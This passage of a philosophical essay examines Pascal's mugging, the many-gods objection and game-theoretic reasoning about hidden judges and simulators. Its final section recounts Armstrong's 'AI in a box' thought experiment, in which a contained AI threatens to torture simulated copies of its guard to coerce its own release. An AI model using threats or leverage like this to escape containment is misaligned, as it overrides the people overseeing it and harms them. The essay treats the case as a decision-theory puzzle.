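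Another response is to treat any chance below a certain threshold as zero. If the threshold is one in a billion, Pascal can ignore the mugger no matter how many days he promises.

The rule can give opposite answers depending on which risks the agent counts separately. Suppose there are a hundred possible judges, each with one chance in two billion of punishing the same act. Counted separately, each risk is below the threshold, so the agent could ignore them all. But if no two of these judges could exist together, the chance that one of them would punish the act is one in 20 million, which is above the threshold.

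Small risks also accumulate. If pressing a button has one chance in two billion of killing the agent, the rule permits a press in exchange for any trivial benefit. After a billion presses, the agent has about a 39 per cent chance of being dead. The agent could avoid this by applying the threshold to its whole life instead of to each act, but then it needs an estimate of everything it will ever do.

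The threshold is also hard to set. The EA Forum page compares work on humanity's long-term future with voting, where a small chance of making a difference doesn't usually seem like a mugging. Someone with a threshold of one in a million would ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election when choosing whether to vote. Any threshold also commits the agent to refusing the trade in Beckstead and Thomas's series that takes the chance from just above the threshold to just below it.

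### Lowering the probability as the stake rises

Pascal could also become more sceptical as the promises grow. Suppose his credence that the mugger will deliver n happy days is never more than 1/(2n). A promise of n days is then worth at most half a Util, so no promise is worth the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, attributes this kind of answer to Baumann.

The post objects that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise depends mainly on whether he has magic powers. If he does, giving Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days may be no harder than giving him ten. An extravagant promise is some evidence of lying, so Pascal's credence should fall somewhat, but it need not fall as fast as the promise grows.

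The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled reason for scepticism, the leverage penalty. Suppose the fate of n people depends on a single person's choice. Someone who reasons as if she were a random one of those people should assign only a 1/n probability to being the one who chooses, which cancels the growth in the stake as n rises. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky complained that the penalty could apply even to hypotheses probable enough to deserve attention.

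The leverage penalty also doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises a longer life to Pascal alone. And it disappears under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors hypotheses with more observers. A hypothesis with n people gains a factor of n from SIA and loses the same factor to the penalty because only one of them makes the choice, so the agent's credence in it ends up where it started. An agent who takes simulators seriously because of SIA therefore can't use the leverage penalty to dismiss their threats.

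Some enormous stakes don't involve magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger points out that the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With an average population of a billion and lifespans of about a hundred years, around ten quadrillion people could live in that time. A mugger who promises to reduce the risk of human extinction can cite this figure, and Pascal can check it himself. If Pascal reduces his credence just because the number is large, he is ignoring ordinary evidence.

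For an unseen judge, everything depends on how fast the credence falls. Suppose an agent gives a total credence of 0.001 to being punished, divided among possible punishments of 2, 4, 8, 16 units and so on:

| Credence in a punishment of 2ⁿ units | Total credence | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × 1/2ⁿ | 0.001 | Infinite, because each possible size adds 0.001 |
| 0.001 × 2/3ⁿ | 0.001 | 0.004 units |

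Every punishment in the table is finite, but the first row still leads to the problem of infinite expected utility. The second row makes the judge negligible. A physical argument for simulators gives no reason to prefer either row, and an agent that chose the second because it was more comfortable would be picking its assumptions to get the answer it wanted.

### Which responses would let an agent disregard unseen judges

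These responses were designed for muggers with almost no credibility, but simulators can be much more credible. Suppose an agent thinks that refusing to comply with a simulator would raise its chance of punishment by one in 10,000, and that it would lose 1 unit by complying. The table compares this simulator with a mugger who has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of carrying out a threat and whose demand would also make the agent lose 1 unit.

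| View of large sanctions | Can the agent ignore the mugger? | Can it ignore the simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility, finite sanction | Only if the sanction is below 10 quadrillion units | Only if the sanction is below 10,000 units |
| Relative or surreal utility, infinite sanction | No, unless its credence is infinitesimal | No |
| No loss can exceed 5,000 units | Yes | Yes, because the expected loss is at most 0.5 |
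| No loss can exceed 1 million units | Yes | No, if the sanction is near the limit, because the expected loss is about 100 |
| Chances below one in a billion count as zero | Yes | Only if the sanction is below 10,000 units |
| Credence falls as the sanction grows | Yes, if it falls fast enough | Yes, if it falls fast enough |

A low limit on utility is the only response in the table that lets the agent dismiss both judges without further assumptions about probability. But a limit of 5,000 times the loss from complying is quite strict. If complying takes the agent a minute, no punishment could count as worse than losing about three and a half days.

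Ignoring small probabilities helps even less than the table suggests, because two large probabilities can differ by a small amount. Suppose the agent is fairly sure that a judge exists and puts its chance of punishment at 0.4 if it complies and 0.4000000001 if it refuses. Both probabilities are far above the threshold, so the agent ignores neither. The difference between them is one in 10 billion, and a sanction of more than 10 billion units would still make the agent comply.

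## Comparing judges who want opposite things

A large punishment gives an agent a reason to comply only if complying makes the punishment less likely. When one possible judge punishes an act and another punishes failing to do it, the agent has to compare the two judges. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager raises this problem.

### From Diderot's imam to the perverse god

The eighteenth-century French writer Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam "could reason just as well this way". Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, examines how far this objection goes. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, Christians and Muslims each have some chance of an infinite reward, so the wager gives no reason to prefer either religion. But someone who believes in neither god still has no chance of one. Diderot's remark therefore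 undermines Pascal's case for Catholicism without helping the atheist.

The atheist could add a third god that saves everybody. All three people then have infinite expected utility, but Duncan points out that atheism is still the riskier bet, because the atheist is saved only if this generous god exists, while a Christian is also saved if the Christian god does.

The atheist therefore needs a god that prefers atheists. According to Duncan, Jeff Jordan, a prolific defender of the wager, traced the first use of such a god against Pascal to an 1898 essay by Leslie Stephen. David Hume had already suggested that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* credits Michael Martin and J. L. Mackie with a modern version, the Professor's God, who rewards people who humbly remain sceptical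 when they lack evidence and punishes those who take up religion out of self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Martin also proposed a "perverse master" who might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. More generally, a perverse judge is one that punishes what another judge would reward.

The rivals don't have to be gods. The Stanford notes mention machines that would give everyone supreme pleasure whatever they believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds, so someone who fills his mind with thoughts of God never does.

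Defenders of Pascal often answer that philosophers made most of these rivals up. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, argues that this is no reason to leave them out, because an invented god is still possible. In his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that calling a god "bizarre" is hard to distinguish from emotional prejudice. It also seems irrational to exclude something one admits is possible when the stakes are high enough. He is right that pointing out who thought of a hypothesis doesn't refute it. However, this only shows that an invented god deserves some credence, and the agent still has to decide how much.

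### The net-probability rule

With a finite sanction, the comparison takes one line of algebra. Let S be the size of the sanction and c the cost of doing the act. Let q₁ be the chance that a judge punishes the agent for omitting the act, and q₂ the chance that a judge punishes it for doing the act. Doing it is worth −c − q₂S and omitting it is worth −q₁S, so the agent should do it only if

(q₁ − q₂) × S > c

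The difference q₁ − q₂ is the net probability. As an example, take a short daily ceremony that costs the agent 1 unit. The sanction is 1,000,000 units, and the chance of punishment for omitting the ceremony is 10 in a million. The result depends on the chance of punishment for performing it:

| Chance of punishment for performing it | Net probability | Net probability × S | Result after the cost |
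|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 2 in a million | +2 | +1 |
| 10 in a million | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 in a million | −2 in a million | −2 | −3 |

In the middle row, the two risks cancel out, so the agent has no reason to perform the ceremony, however severe the punishment. It should then act as if it had never thought about judges.

Unless the balance is exact, a larger sanction makes small differences matter more. If S is a trillion, the first row is worth almost 2 million units and the last row slightly less than −2 million. Their estimates differ by only four in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell two kinds of god apart that finely. With infinite sanctions, relative and surreal utilities lead to the same comparison, except that the ordinary downside matters only if the balance is exact.

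Duncan derives the same rule for religion. If H is the value of heaven and f is the worldly advantage of atheism, he finds that Christianity is a better bet than atheism when the Christian god's probability exceeds the sceptic-favoring god's by more than f/H. Because H is enormous, f/H is practically zero. If the probabilities were 0.00002 and 0.00001, Christianity would be a far better bet, even though both gods would almost certainly not exist.

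The rule assumes that all the judges are equally severe. If those that object to the ceremony punish 1.5 times as hard as those that demand it, the first row of the table becomes 10 − 1.5 × 8 = −2. After subtracting the 1 unit the ceremony uses, the agent loses 3 units instead of gaining 1. An agent therefore also has to consider whether judges who want one thing tend to be harsher than judges who want the opposite.

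### Tradition

Defenders of the wager try to show that it favours traditional religion. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) presents Jordan's argument that people may ignore "maximally implausible" hypotheses even when these are logically possible. Someone betting on a coin toss, for example, properly ignores the possibility that the coin will land on its edge. Jordan thinks we may ignore invented gods in the same way because no living tradition supports them. Newly invented gods lack the scrutiny that generations of thinkers have given the traditional religions.

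Pasternack thinks this scrutiny counts for little. Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton, but he didn't know Newton's law of inertia, which undermined his argument that moving things need a first mover. The belief that demons spread disease was also traditional for centuries. Pasternack adds that under Jordan's rule, the first Christians and Muslims would have had to reject their own religions, since these were new at the time. Some rival views also have traditional support, including the Christian doctrine that everyone will be saved.

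These are good reasons to think tradition is weak evidence, but if the sanction is large enough, weak evidence may be enough for a defender. Oppy's *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* notes that atheists and agnostics typically think they have no more reason, or "hardly any more", to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. Having hardly any more reason is very different from having no more. If the Christian God has a probability of 10.1 in a million and an opposed god has 10 in a million, the net probability is one in ten million. With a sanction of a billion units, the net expected sanction is 100 units.

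The word "countless" may help the critic, because the rule compares totals. A hundred invented gods, each with a probability of 0.1 in a million, would together balance a traditional god with a probability of 10 in a million. But invented gods count against a prayer only if they would punish it. Pasternack discusses a god that demands purple slippers indoors. An agent could wear the slippers and say the prayer, unless one of the two gods insists on exclusive devotion, as the God of the Bible does. If the agent refuses the slippers, the slipper god punishes it whether or not it prays, so that risk doesn't affect the choice to pray. Most invented gods are irrelevant to any particular act, and a critic who lists hundreds of them has to say how many would punish it.

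### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger prefer the simplest god. According to Armour-Garb's *Betting on God* (1999), they treat the choice between gods like the choice between scientific theories that all fit the data, where scientists often favor the simplest. Armour-Garb denies that simplicity solves the problem, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who think the wager can lead as far as belief in some god or other.

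Simplicity is a reason to give less weight to some rival judges. The philosopher Richard Gale imagined a god that saves only believers who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another that requires two cracks, and so on. Each of these gods needs an extra detail that has no explanation. Simplicity helps much less against a perverse judge, because "it rewards everyone who believes in it" and "it rewards everyone who doesn't" are about equally simple rules. Favoring the first requires a claim about the god's motives that explains why it would want believers.

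Schlesinger also appeals to the Principle of Sufficient Reason, the claim that everything has an explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who accepts a version strong enough to lead to God is probably a theist already and doesn't need the wager.

### Starting with a high credence in one religion

In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Rota (2016) argues that a serious commitment to a Christian life is rational for someone who rationally thinks Christianity is at least 50% likely to be true. This version drops the claim that any chance of God is enough. The podcast Trinities presents his argument as a comparison for people whose most compelling options are Christianity and naturalism, the view that nature is all there is.

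The net-probability rule shows why a high starting credence in Christianity helps. If that credence is at least one half, all the opposed gods together have at most one half, so the net probability can't be negative, and it is positive if the agent gives any credence to naturalism. With 0.5 for Christianity, 0.4 for naturalism and 0.1 for gods that would punish Christians, the net probability is 0.4. Doubling the credence in the hostile gods at naturalism's expense still leaves 0.3. This answers the many-gods objection, as long as the hostile gods are not much harsher than the Christian one. But it requires Rota to show that Christianity is as likely as not, and Pascal wanted to avoid having to show that. Rota claims that with practical reasoning, the traditional arguments no longer have to make God's existence much more likely than not.

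*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (Lebens, 2020) argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. There would then be a Jewish Pascal, a Christian one and a Muslim one, each with his own wager. This may well be right about blame, but a possibility doesn't become less likely because someone is blameless for ignoring it. The three Pascals can't all be safe from punishment, and the argument doesn't help someone who has considered all three religions choose between them.

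### Bartha's deliberation model

Bartha's relative utilities solve the problem of infinite rewards, but they leave the agent to choose among gods. In later work, which Oppy describes and criticises, Bartha lets the wagers compete. The agent starts with a credence in each god and calculates the expected relative utility of wagering on each one. It then adjusts its credences:

new credence in a god = old credence × (expected utility of wagering on that god ÷ average expected utility)

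The agent averages the value of the wagers, weighting each by its credence in the corresponding god. It then shifts credence towards gods that are better than average to bet on, and repeats this until its credences settle.

In the simplest case, a jealous god rewards only those who wager on it, and a very nice god rewards everyone. If the agent gives each a credence of one half, wagering on the jealous god is worth 1, because both gods would reward it. Wagering on the very nice god is worth 0.5, because only that god would reward it, so the average is 0.75. The credence in the jealous god rises to 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. In the following rounds it rises to 0.86, 0.98 and 0.999. The very nice god loses credence because it rewards people whether or not they wager on it, so they have no reason to choose it.

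Bartha requires the final credences to be stable, so that they return to the same values after a small disturbance. They must also survive the addition of new gods to the list. He considers jealous gods, very nice gods, perverse gods that don't reward their own followers, indifferent gods and several others, and argues that credence should end up with a jealous god. Pascal's God is a jealous god, so if the model works, perverse gods don't undermine the wager. Bartha was unsure whether other types of god could also pass the test.

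Oppy proposes one, a member of a "jealous cartel". This is a group of gods, each of which rewards anyone who wagers on any member of the group. His example has five gods: a lone jealous god, a cartel of two, a very nice god and a very perverse god that rewards everyone except its own followers. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in each, Bartha's rule gives these results:

| Round | Lone jealous god | Cartel (both members) | The other two gods |
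|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.772 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.941 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The lone jealous god first gains credence from the two easygoing gods, then loses it to the cartel. It wins only if the agent starts with more credence in it than in the cartel, which gets harder as the cartel grows. The cartel isn't stable in Bartha's strict sense, because a disturbance can shift credence from one member to another and nothing shifts it back. But all the credence stays within the cartel, and Oppy asks why an agent should want more stability than that. The reply succeeds, since Bartha's list already contains gods with much stranger motives than a cartel's.

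Oppy's other example matters more for unseen judges in general. He imagines a god that rewards virtue but not acts that ultimately aim to maximise expected utility. This god rewards people for refusing to wager, so no wager corresponds to it, and Bartha's rule has nothing to adjust. Many of the judges that people infer from physics would be similar. A simulator that wanted drama, or a civilisation that wanted us to leave other planets alone, would reward certain conduct whether or not the agent had ever thought of that judge.

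Adjusting credences in this way is also a mistake, because even if jealous simulators may be good ones to bet on, that is not evidence that they exist. An agent that followed the rule could begin with a credence of 0.2 in a jealous simulator and end up almost certain that one exists without learning anything new.

### Duncan's defeat and revival of the objection

Duncan distinguishes two versions of the many-gods objection. The ambitious version holds that any nonzero chance of a god who favors sceptics defeats the wager, because atheism then has infinite expected utility too. He rejects it because, like Jackson and Rogers, he thinks a likely infinite prize is better than an unlikely one. A decision theory that respects this must also consider how probable each god is when comparing them. Duncan suggests treating heaven as an arbitrarily large finite good.

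Duncan's modest version of the objection is that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more likely. He accepts that scripture may slightly favor the Christian god, though he considers it extremely weak evidence. He then argues that any god who saves people only for having the right beliefs is unjust, because honest belief and honest disbelief are both morally innocent. Philip Quinn had defended such a god by arguing that nobody deserves salvation, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan compares this god to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children earned the candy, but it is still unfair to leave one out for having red hair.

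If God is morally perfect, both gods are very unlikely, and Duncan puts each at a small fraction of one per cent at most. But he thinks moral perfection counts slightly less against the sceptic-favoring god. Pascal's wager is addressed to people without sufficient evidence for God, and among them an atheist follows the evidence while a believer goes beyond it. A god that rewarded the atheist would at least be rewarding a virtue. Since scripture slightly favors the other god, Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which god is more likely.

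Saying that the agent can't tell which probability is larger is more persuasive than claiming that the two are exactly equal, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The agent should do whatever is easier if the probabilities are equal, but the rule doesn't determine what it should do if it can't tell which is larger.

The moral argument also depends on God being perfect. An unjust god might favor Christians or sceptics for no good reason, and the injustice would not count against its existence. Duncan replies that scripture describes a perfect god and so doesn't support an unjust one that favors Christians. Since neither morality nor scripture helps, he sees no reason to think one unjust god more likely than the other. His argument from scripture is a little hasty, because a vain god that wanted worshippers might well have inspired a book that called it perfect. But his conclusion is reasonable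 for a judge that has left no book.

### Pasternack's tests for admitting a god

Pasternack, writing before Duncan, looks for tests that an atheist could accept because they come from the practice of wagering. His first test excludes tricksters such as the Norse god Loki, who might reward one follower and refuse another on a whim. He argues that the agent can't calculate the value of following such a god. But the net-probability rule still applies to an erratic judge. If the judge punishes half of those who act and half of those who don't, the two risks cancel. If it punishes 50 per cent of those who act and 60 per cent of those who don't, the agent has a reason to act.

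His second test removes gods that treat all people alike, whether they save or damn everyone. The net-probability rule also removes them, because they contribute equally to both sides.

The third test concerns a god that deceives us about arithmetic or logic. Pasternack argues that people who choose to believe in this god contradict themselves, because they relied on their reasoning to choose it and now believe that their reasoning is unreliable. This is a good argument against basing a plan on the deceiver, but it doesn't show that the deceiver is unlikely. An agent can give a hypothesis some credence without committing to it. The same is true of a simulator that might tamper with people's thoughts.

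The purple-slipper god passes these three tests if slippers are as trivial as they seem, so Pasternack needs a fourth. He takes it from Immanuel Kant, who argued that practical reasoning must presuppose a just universe in which happiness ultimately goes to those who deserve it. Such a universe could not have a god that damns good people for wearing the wrong slippers. Pasternack acknowledges that the test works only if Kant, or someone with a similar view, is right. There is reason to doubt this, since people living under a tyrant who insisted on purple slippers could plan sensibly around his wishes without believing that he was just.

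Pasternack aims to shift the burden to the critics, who would have to check each new god against the tests. He doesn't claim to have a complete rebuttal. The perverse judges that cause the most trouble pass the first three tests easily, because they apply a consistent rule, treat people differently according to what they do, and leave everyone's reasoning intact.

### Judges with no scripture or testimony

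An agent that suspects simulators or distant civilisations because of a physical argument can use few of these defences:

| Defence | What it requires | Does it help with such judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | A religion that generations have examined | No, because no such tradition exists |
| Simplicity | A criterion simpler than its rivals | It counts against arbitrary details, but rarely between a rule and its opposite |
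| Rota's version | A credence of at least one half in one religion | No, because the physical argument doesn't identify a criterion |
| Bartha's model | Judges that reward people for wagering on them | Only if a judge wants recognition |
| Duncan's moral argument | A morally perfect judge | No, because nothing shows that simulators are perfect |
| Pasternack's first three tests | Judges that are consistent, selective and not deceptive | They leave perverse judges in place |
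| Pasternack's fourth test | A universe that is ultimately just | Only if Kant's argument is right and covers finite judges |

Better evidence for the physical argument would not help the agent choose. If an agent becomes twice as confident that simulators exist but learns nothing about what they want, q₁ and q₂ both double. Two equal risks of 10 in a million become 20 in a million each and still cancel. Risks of 12 and 10 in a million become 24 and 20, so the difference doubles but still favors the same choice.

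The agent has to rely on evidence about motives, which can make one judge more likely than its opposite. If a simulator would have more plausible reasons to dislike cruelty than to dislike kindness, judges that dislike cruelty deserve more credence. Assigning the same probability to a judge that punishes cruelty and one that punishes kindness, just because they are opposites, would repeat the mistake of treating every criterion as equally likely.

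Some perverse simulators have good motives, however. One that wanted to know whether people behave decently when they expect nothing in return would have no use for people who were kind out of fear, and might penalize them for conduct that a simpler judge would reward. An agent can't dismiss this possibility, since people design experiments with similar aims. It is most relevant to agents that are trying to please a judge.

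How much the agent needs to know depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of an act of cruelty, there is a one in a thousand chance of a judge that cares. If the sanction is 1,000,000 units and refraining means a certain loss of 1 unit, the agent breaks even when such a judge is 50.05 per cent likely to punish the cruelty and 49.95 per cent likely to punish refraining from it. Refraining has a net expected gain of 99 units at the example's 55 to 45 split, and a net expected loss of 101 units if the split is reversed.

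## Reasoning about judges who act strategically

So far the agent has treated each judge's behavior as fixed, but a judge with aims of its own may decide whether to show itself, and whether to punish, based on how it expects the agent to respond. Game theory studies situations where each party's best choice depends on what the other does. It can help an agent that has no direct evidence about a judge, because only some aims would give the judge a reason to stay hidden.

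### The Revelation Game

The political scientist Steven Brams designed a game between a person and a superior being. The being chooses whether to reveal itself, and the person chooses whether to believe that it exists. A person who doesn't believe suspends judgment rather than concluding that there is no such being. Brams called this the Belief Game in *Belief in God* (1982) and renamed it the Revelation Game in *The Rationality of Belief in a Superior Being*, a chapter of a book he published the next year.

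The being's main goal is for the person to believe in it, and its secondary goal is to stay hidden. The person mainly wants the evidence to confirm whatever he or she has concluded, and secondarily would like to believe. Each player therefore ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The being's rank comes first:

| | The person believes | The person doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| The being reveals itself | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
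| The being stays hidden | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The being does better by hiding than by revealing itself, whether the person believes (4 rather than 3) or doesn't (2 rather than 1), so hiding is its dominant strategy. The person knows the being's preferences and therefore expects it to hide. If it hides, the person gets 2 by believing and 3 by not believing, so the person doesn't believe. The result is (2, 3), although both would have preferred (3, 4), where the being reveals itself and the person believes.

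Foreseeing the person's choice doesn't help the being, because it would hide in either case. The being would do better if the person could foresee its choice, because it would then know that revealing itself leads to belief and hiding leads to disbelief. It would therefore reveal itself and get 3 instead of 2. The outcome is the same if the being moves first and the person sees what it did. Brams doubts that an agnostic would see the game this way, since someone who doesn't know whether the being exists has no reason to expect it to move first.

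In *The Revelation Game*, mathew argues that the result is trivial, since the being hides only because the rules make hiding one of its goals. He asks why it should have those two goals, in that order, and no others. Brams concedes that the being's preferences are the hardest to establish. He bases them on the God of the Hebrew Bible, who prized faith and almost never appeared in physical form. He also shows that the paradox disappears if the being prefers to reveal itself to people who believe, and both players can then have their best outcome.

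The criticism is more damaging for judges inferred from physics, because no scripture describes their preferences. For example, a simulator doing research might prefer to stay hidden and want its subjects not to believe in it, in case belief changed their behavior. Hiding is still its dominant strategy and the person still doesn't believe, but this is now the judge's best outcome instead of its second worst. A judge that wants people to believe in it and one that wants them not to would therefore both be silent, so the person can't tell from the silence which kind of judge they face.

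In *Superior Beings*, Brams asks whether a person could tell from the outcome of a game that the other player was superior. In the Revelation Game, an all-knowing being gets its second-worst outcome while an ordinary person gets his second-best, so an observer might well think the person had the advantage. Brams calls superiority "undecidable" when the outcome doesn't reveal it. Of the 57 games in which two players with two options each disagree about which outcome is best, he counts 24 as wholly or partly undecidable. In seven more, none of the three kinds of power he studies makes any difference, and including these would bring the total to 31.

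He presents these results as conceptual guides, not scientific findings. The total is the number of game types, and nobody knows how often a judge would play each type with us. Still, the examples show that an agent can't rule out a powerful judge just because nothing in its life looks like the work of one.

### What a judge's silence shows

Brams points out that an agnostic can't distinguish a being that chooses to hide from one that doesn't exist. How much the agent should learn from silence depends on how likely the judge would be to have revealed itself by now if it existed. Let p be the agent's credence in the judge before it considers the silence, and r the chance that an existing judge would have revealed itself. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence, the credence after silence is

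p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With a starting credence of 0.2, the results are:

| Chance that the judge would have revealed itself | Credence after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0 |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Pascal's Wager*, published in *Economics and Philosophy*, covers the last row. It treats the wager as a sequential game, in which the players take turns and the person can learn from earlier moves. If a judge's strategy is to reveal itself, its silence drives the probability that it exists to zero. Silence counts heavily even if the strategy isn't certain to work at once. If the judge has a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each year, 50 years of silence reduce a credence of 0.2 that it exists to about 0.0013.

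In the Revelation Game, whether the being reveals itself depends on the order of play. It reveals itself if it moves first and the person can see its move, so silence shows that there is no such being. If neither sees the other's move, the being hides, and silence doesn't show whether it exists. Even an agent that knew a judge's aims exactly would therefore need to know the order of play to interpret the judge's silence.

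Some judges would stay silent whatever they wanted. A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon can't send us a signal, and a god that judges people after death may have no reason to announce itself earlier. For these judges, r is close to zero. Silence therefore affects which judges the agent should worry about as well as how much it should worry. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 in judges that would certainly have revealed themselves and 0.1 in judges that never would. After silence, its total credence falls from 0.2 to about 0.11, all of it in the second kind.

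### Hoey's threshold

Hoey (2018), in *God exists with probability 1/(H+1)*, analyses a judge whose criterion is known. God rewards people for being good and punishes them for being bad, and without God it is more fun to be bad. H is the size of the reward or punishment, measured in units of what is at stake if there is no God:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Be good | H | −1 |
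| Be bad | −H | 1 |

If the person's credence in God is p, being good is worth pH − (1 − p) and being bad is worth −pH + (1 − p). These are equal when pH = 1 − p, so the threshold is p = 1/(H + 1). The person should be good if p is above the threshold and bad if it is below. The threshold is one in ten if H is 9, and one in a million if H is 999,999.

The algebra is correct, but Hoey draws a stronger conclusion from it. In his game, God is a player who chooses whether to exist, and prefers to exist if people are good but not if they are bad. The game has three equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. In the first, God exists and people are good. In the second, God doesn't exist and people are bad. In the third, both players choose at random, with people good half the time and God existing with probability 1/(H + 1). Since real people are neither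 perfectly good nor perfectly bad, Hoey concludes that they must be in the third equilibrium. He infers that a rational but imperfect person can't believe in an infinitely powerful God, because 1/(H + 1) approaches zero as H grows.

This doesn't follow. Existence is not a strategy, because a being that doesn't exist can't choose anything. The figure 1/(H + 1) is the credence at which the person would be indifferent between good and bad behavior. It comes entirely from the person's own payoffs, so it is not evidence about God. People may also behave well on some days and badly on others because their temptations vary, not because they are playing a random strategy. As the possible punishment grows, the figure falls, so a weaker belief is enough to justify being good, which is almost the opposite of what Hoey's title suggests.

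Hoey's game makes more sense if God is certain to exist and chooses whether to check on people. Then 1/(H + 1) is the lowest rate of checking that makes good behavior worthwhile. If H is 99, a judge that checked slightly more than one act in a hundred would give people enough reason to behave, much as a transport company can get most passengers to buy tickets by checking only a few people's tickets.

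The threshold depends on how sure the agent is of what the judge approves of. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to the judge rewarding the act it considers good, and 1 − s to the judge punishing it. The expected sanction is then multiplied by 2s − 1, and the threshold becomes 1/((2s − 1)H + 1). With an H of 99, an agent that is sure of the criterion needs a credence above 0.01 to make the act worthwhile. If it is only 55 per cent sure, it needs about 0.09. At 50 per cent the threshold is 1, because the possible reward and punishment cancel out.

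### Whether a hidden rule can deter anyone

A judge that punishes people to influence their behavior has a strong reason to tell them its rules. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a promise to do something that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would rather not do. Carrying out a failed threat brings no further benefit, so the threatener has to commit itself in advance, and Schelling writes that both the threat and the commitment "have to be communicated". For example, a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family. Schelling suggests that a law confining the friends and relatives of kidnap victims could make kidnapping unprofitable, though he admits that it may be impractical.

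A threat has to communicate which act will bring punishment, as well as that the threatener is dangerous. Schelling says a threat should be tied to visible acts and leave little room for judgment, because the threatened party will doubt a vague one. He also says the threatener should, where possible, divide it into a series of small threats, so that punishing the first few offences teaches people that it intends to punish the rest. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling adds that violence influences people's choices when they believe it can still be withheld. People who don't know which act will be punished have no way to avoid the punishment.

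Suppose a judge wants a thousand people to turn left at a fork in the road, but doesn't tell them. About half turn left anyway. If the judge then punishes the rest, it uses effort without having changed anyone's direction. A judge that wanted to steer people would have posted a sign. If there is no sign, the agent can infer that the judge doesn't exist, can't communicate or isn't trying to steer anyone.

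This is a good argument against arbitrary hidden rules, but people can sometimes guess a rule without a message. Schelling also studies tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an understanding with incomplete communication or none. A distant civilisation that can't send signals might punish cruelty because it expects other civilisations to work out that somebody would. It would have no such reason to punish people for failing to clap a certain number of times a day. So if a silent judge is trying to influence anyone's behaviour, its rule is probably one that many different minds would think of.

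The other gap is that a judge may punish one person to influence another. A simulator could punish one group as a lesson to a second group that it talks to. The first group would then receive no warning, even though the simulator's motive was deterrence.

### Judges that test, select or take revenge

A judge may also have motives that don't require anyone to know its rules, such as testing people. The simulator mentioned earlier, which wants to know whether people are decent when they expect nothing in return, would spoil its experiment by announcing its rules.

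A hidden judge might also watch how people behave in order to select among them by a criterion it doesn't reveal, as a dog breeder chooses the calmest puppies. At the end of *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might simulate agents with different values to find out which would make good bargaining partners. If so, his kindness to a beggar might persuade distant minds to be friendlier to values like his. He says he still needs to think this through.

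A judge might instead want retribution and punish people because it thinks they deserve it, whether or not this changes anyone's behavior. Schelling notes that a threatener may pretend to be so vengeful that it would punish even when doing so harms itself, and that seeming this vengeful is easiest for people who really are. A truly vengeful judge wouldn't need anyone else to see the punishment. But if its idea of what people deserve resembled ours, it would have a reason to excuse those who couldn't have known the rule.

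The deterrence argument therefore lowers the agent's credence in judges that want to steer its conduct, but not in judges that test, select or take revenge. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.1 in each kind. It thinks the first kind would have announced their rules with a probability of 0.9 and the second kind never would. If no rules are announced, its credence in the first kind falls to about 0.011 and its credence in the second rises slightly, to about 0.11.

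The agent can't do much to please the remaining judges, because a judge that selects for character, such as a tester, doesn't want people who are only trying to please it. If these judges value honesty and kindness, an agent that tries to be honest and kind for ordinary reasons gives them what they are looking for. If they value something else, the agent has no way of knowing what it is.

### The AI in the box

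Some threats are worth making only if the victim gives in. LessWrong's *AI boxing (containment)* lists Stuart Armstrong's February 2010 post *The AI in a box boxes you*. In Alexander's retelling, people have locked a superintelligent AI in a box, where it can only compute and talk. It tells its guard that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The guard replies that he doesn't care about his copies. The AI then says that it created them five minutes ago and that they are all hearing this message, and asks how likely he is to be the original.

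If the AI is telling the truth, there are 1,000,001 listeners, and the guard has about one chance in a million of being the original. Even if he thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that it is telling the truth, he has about a 1 per cent chance of being a copy. Suppose that he considers only his own interests, that giving in would spare him torture if he is a copy, and that releasing the AI would harm him only if he is the original. He should then give in if the torture would be more than 99 times as bad for him as the release.

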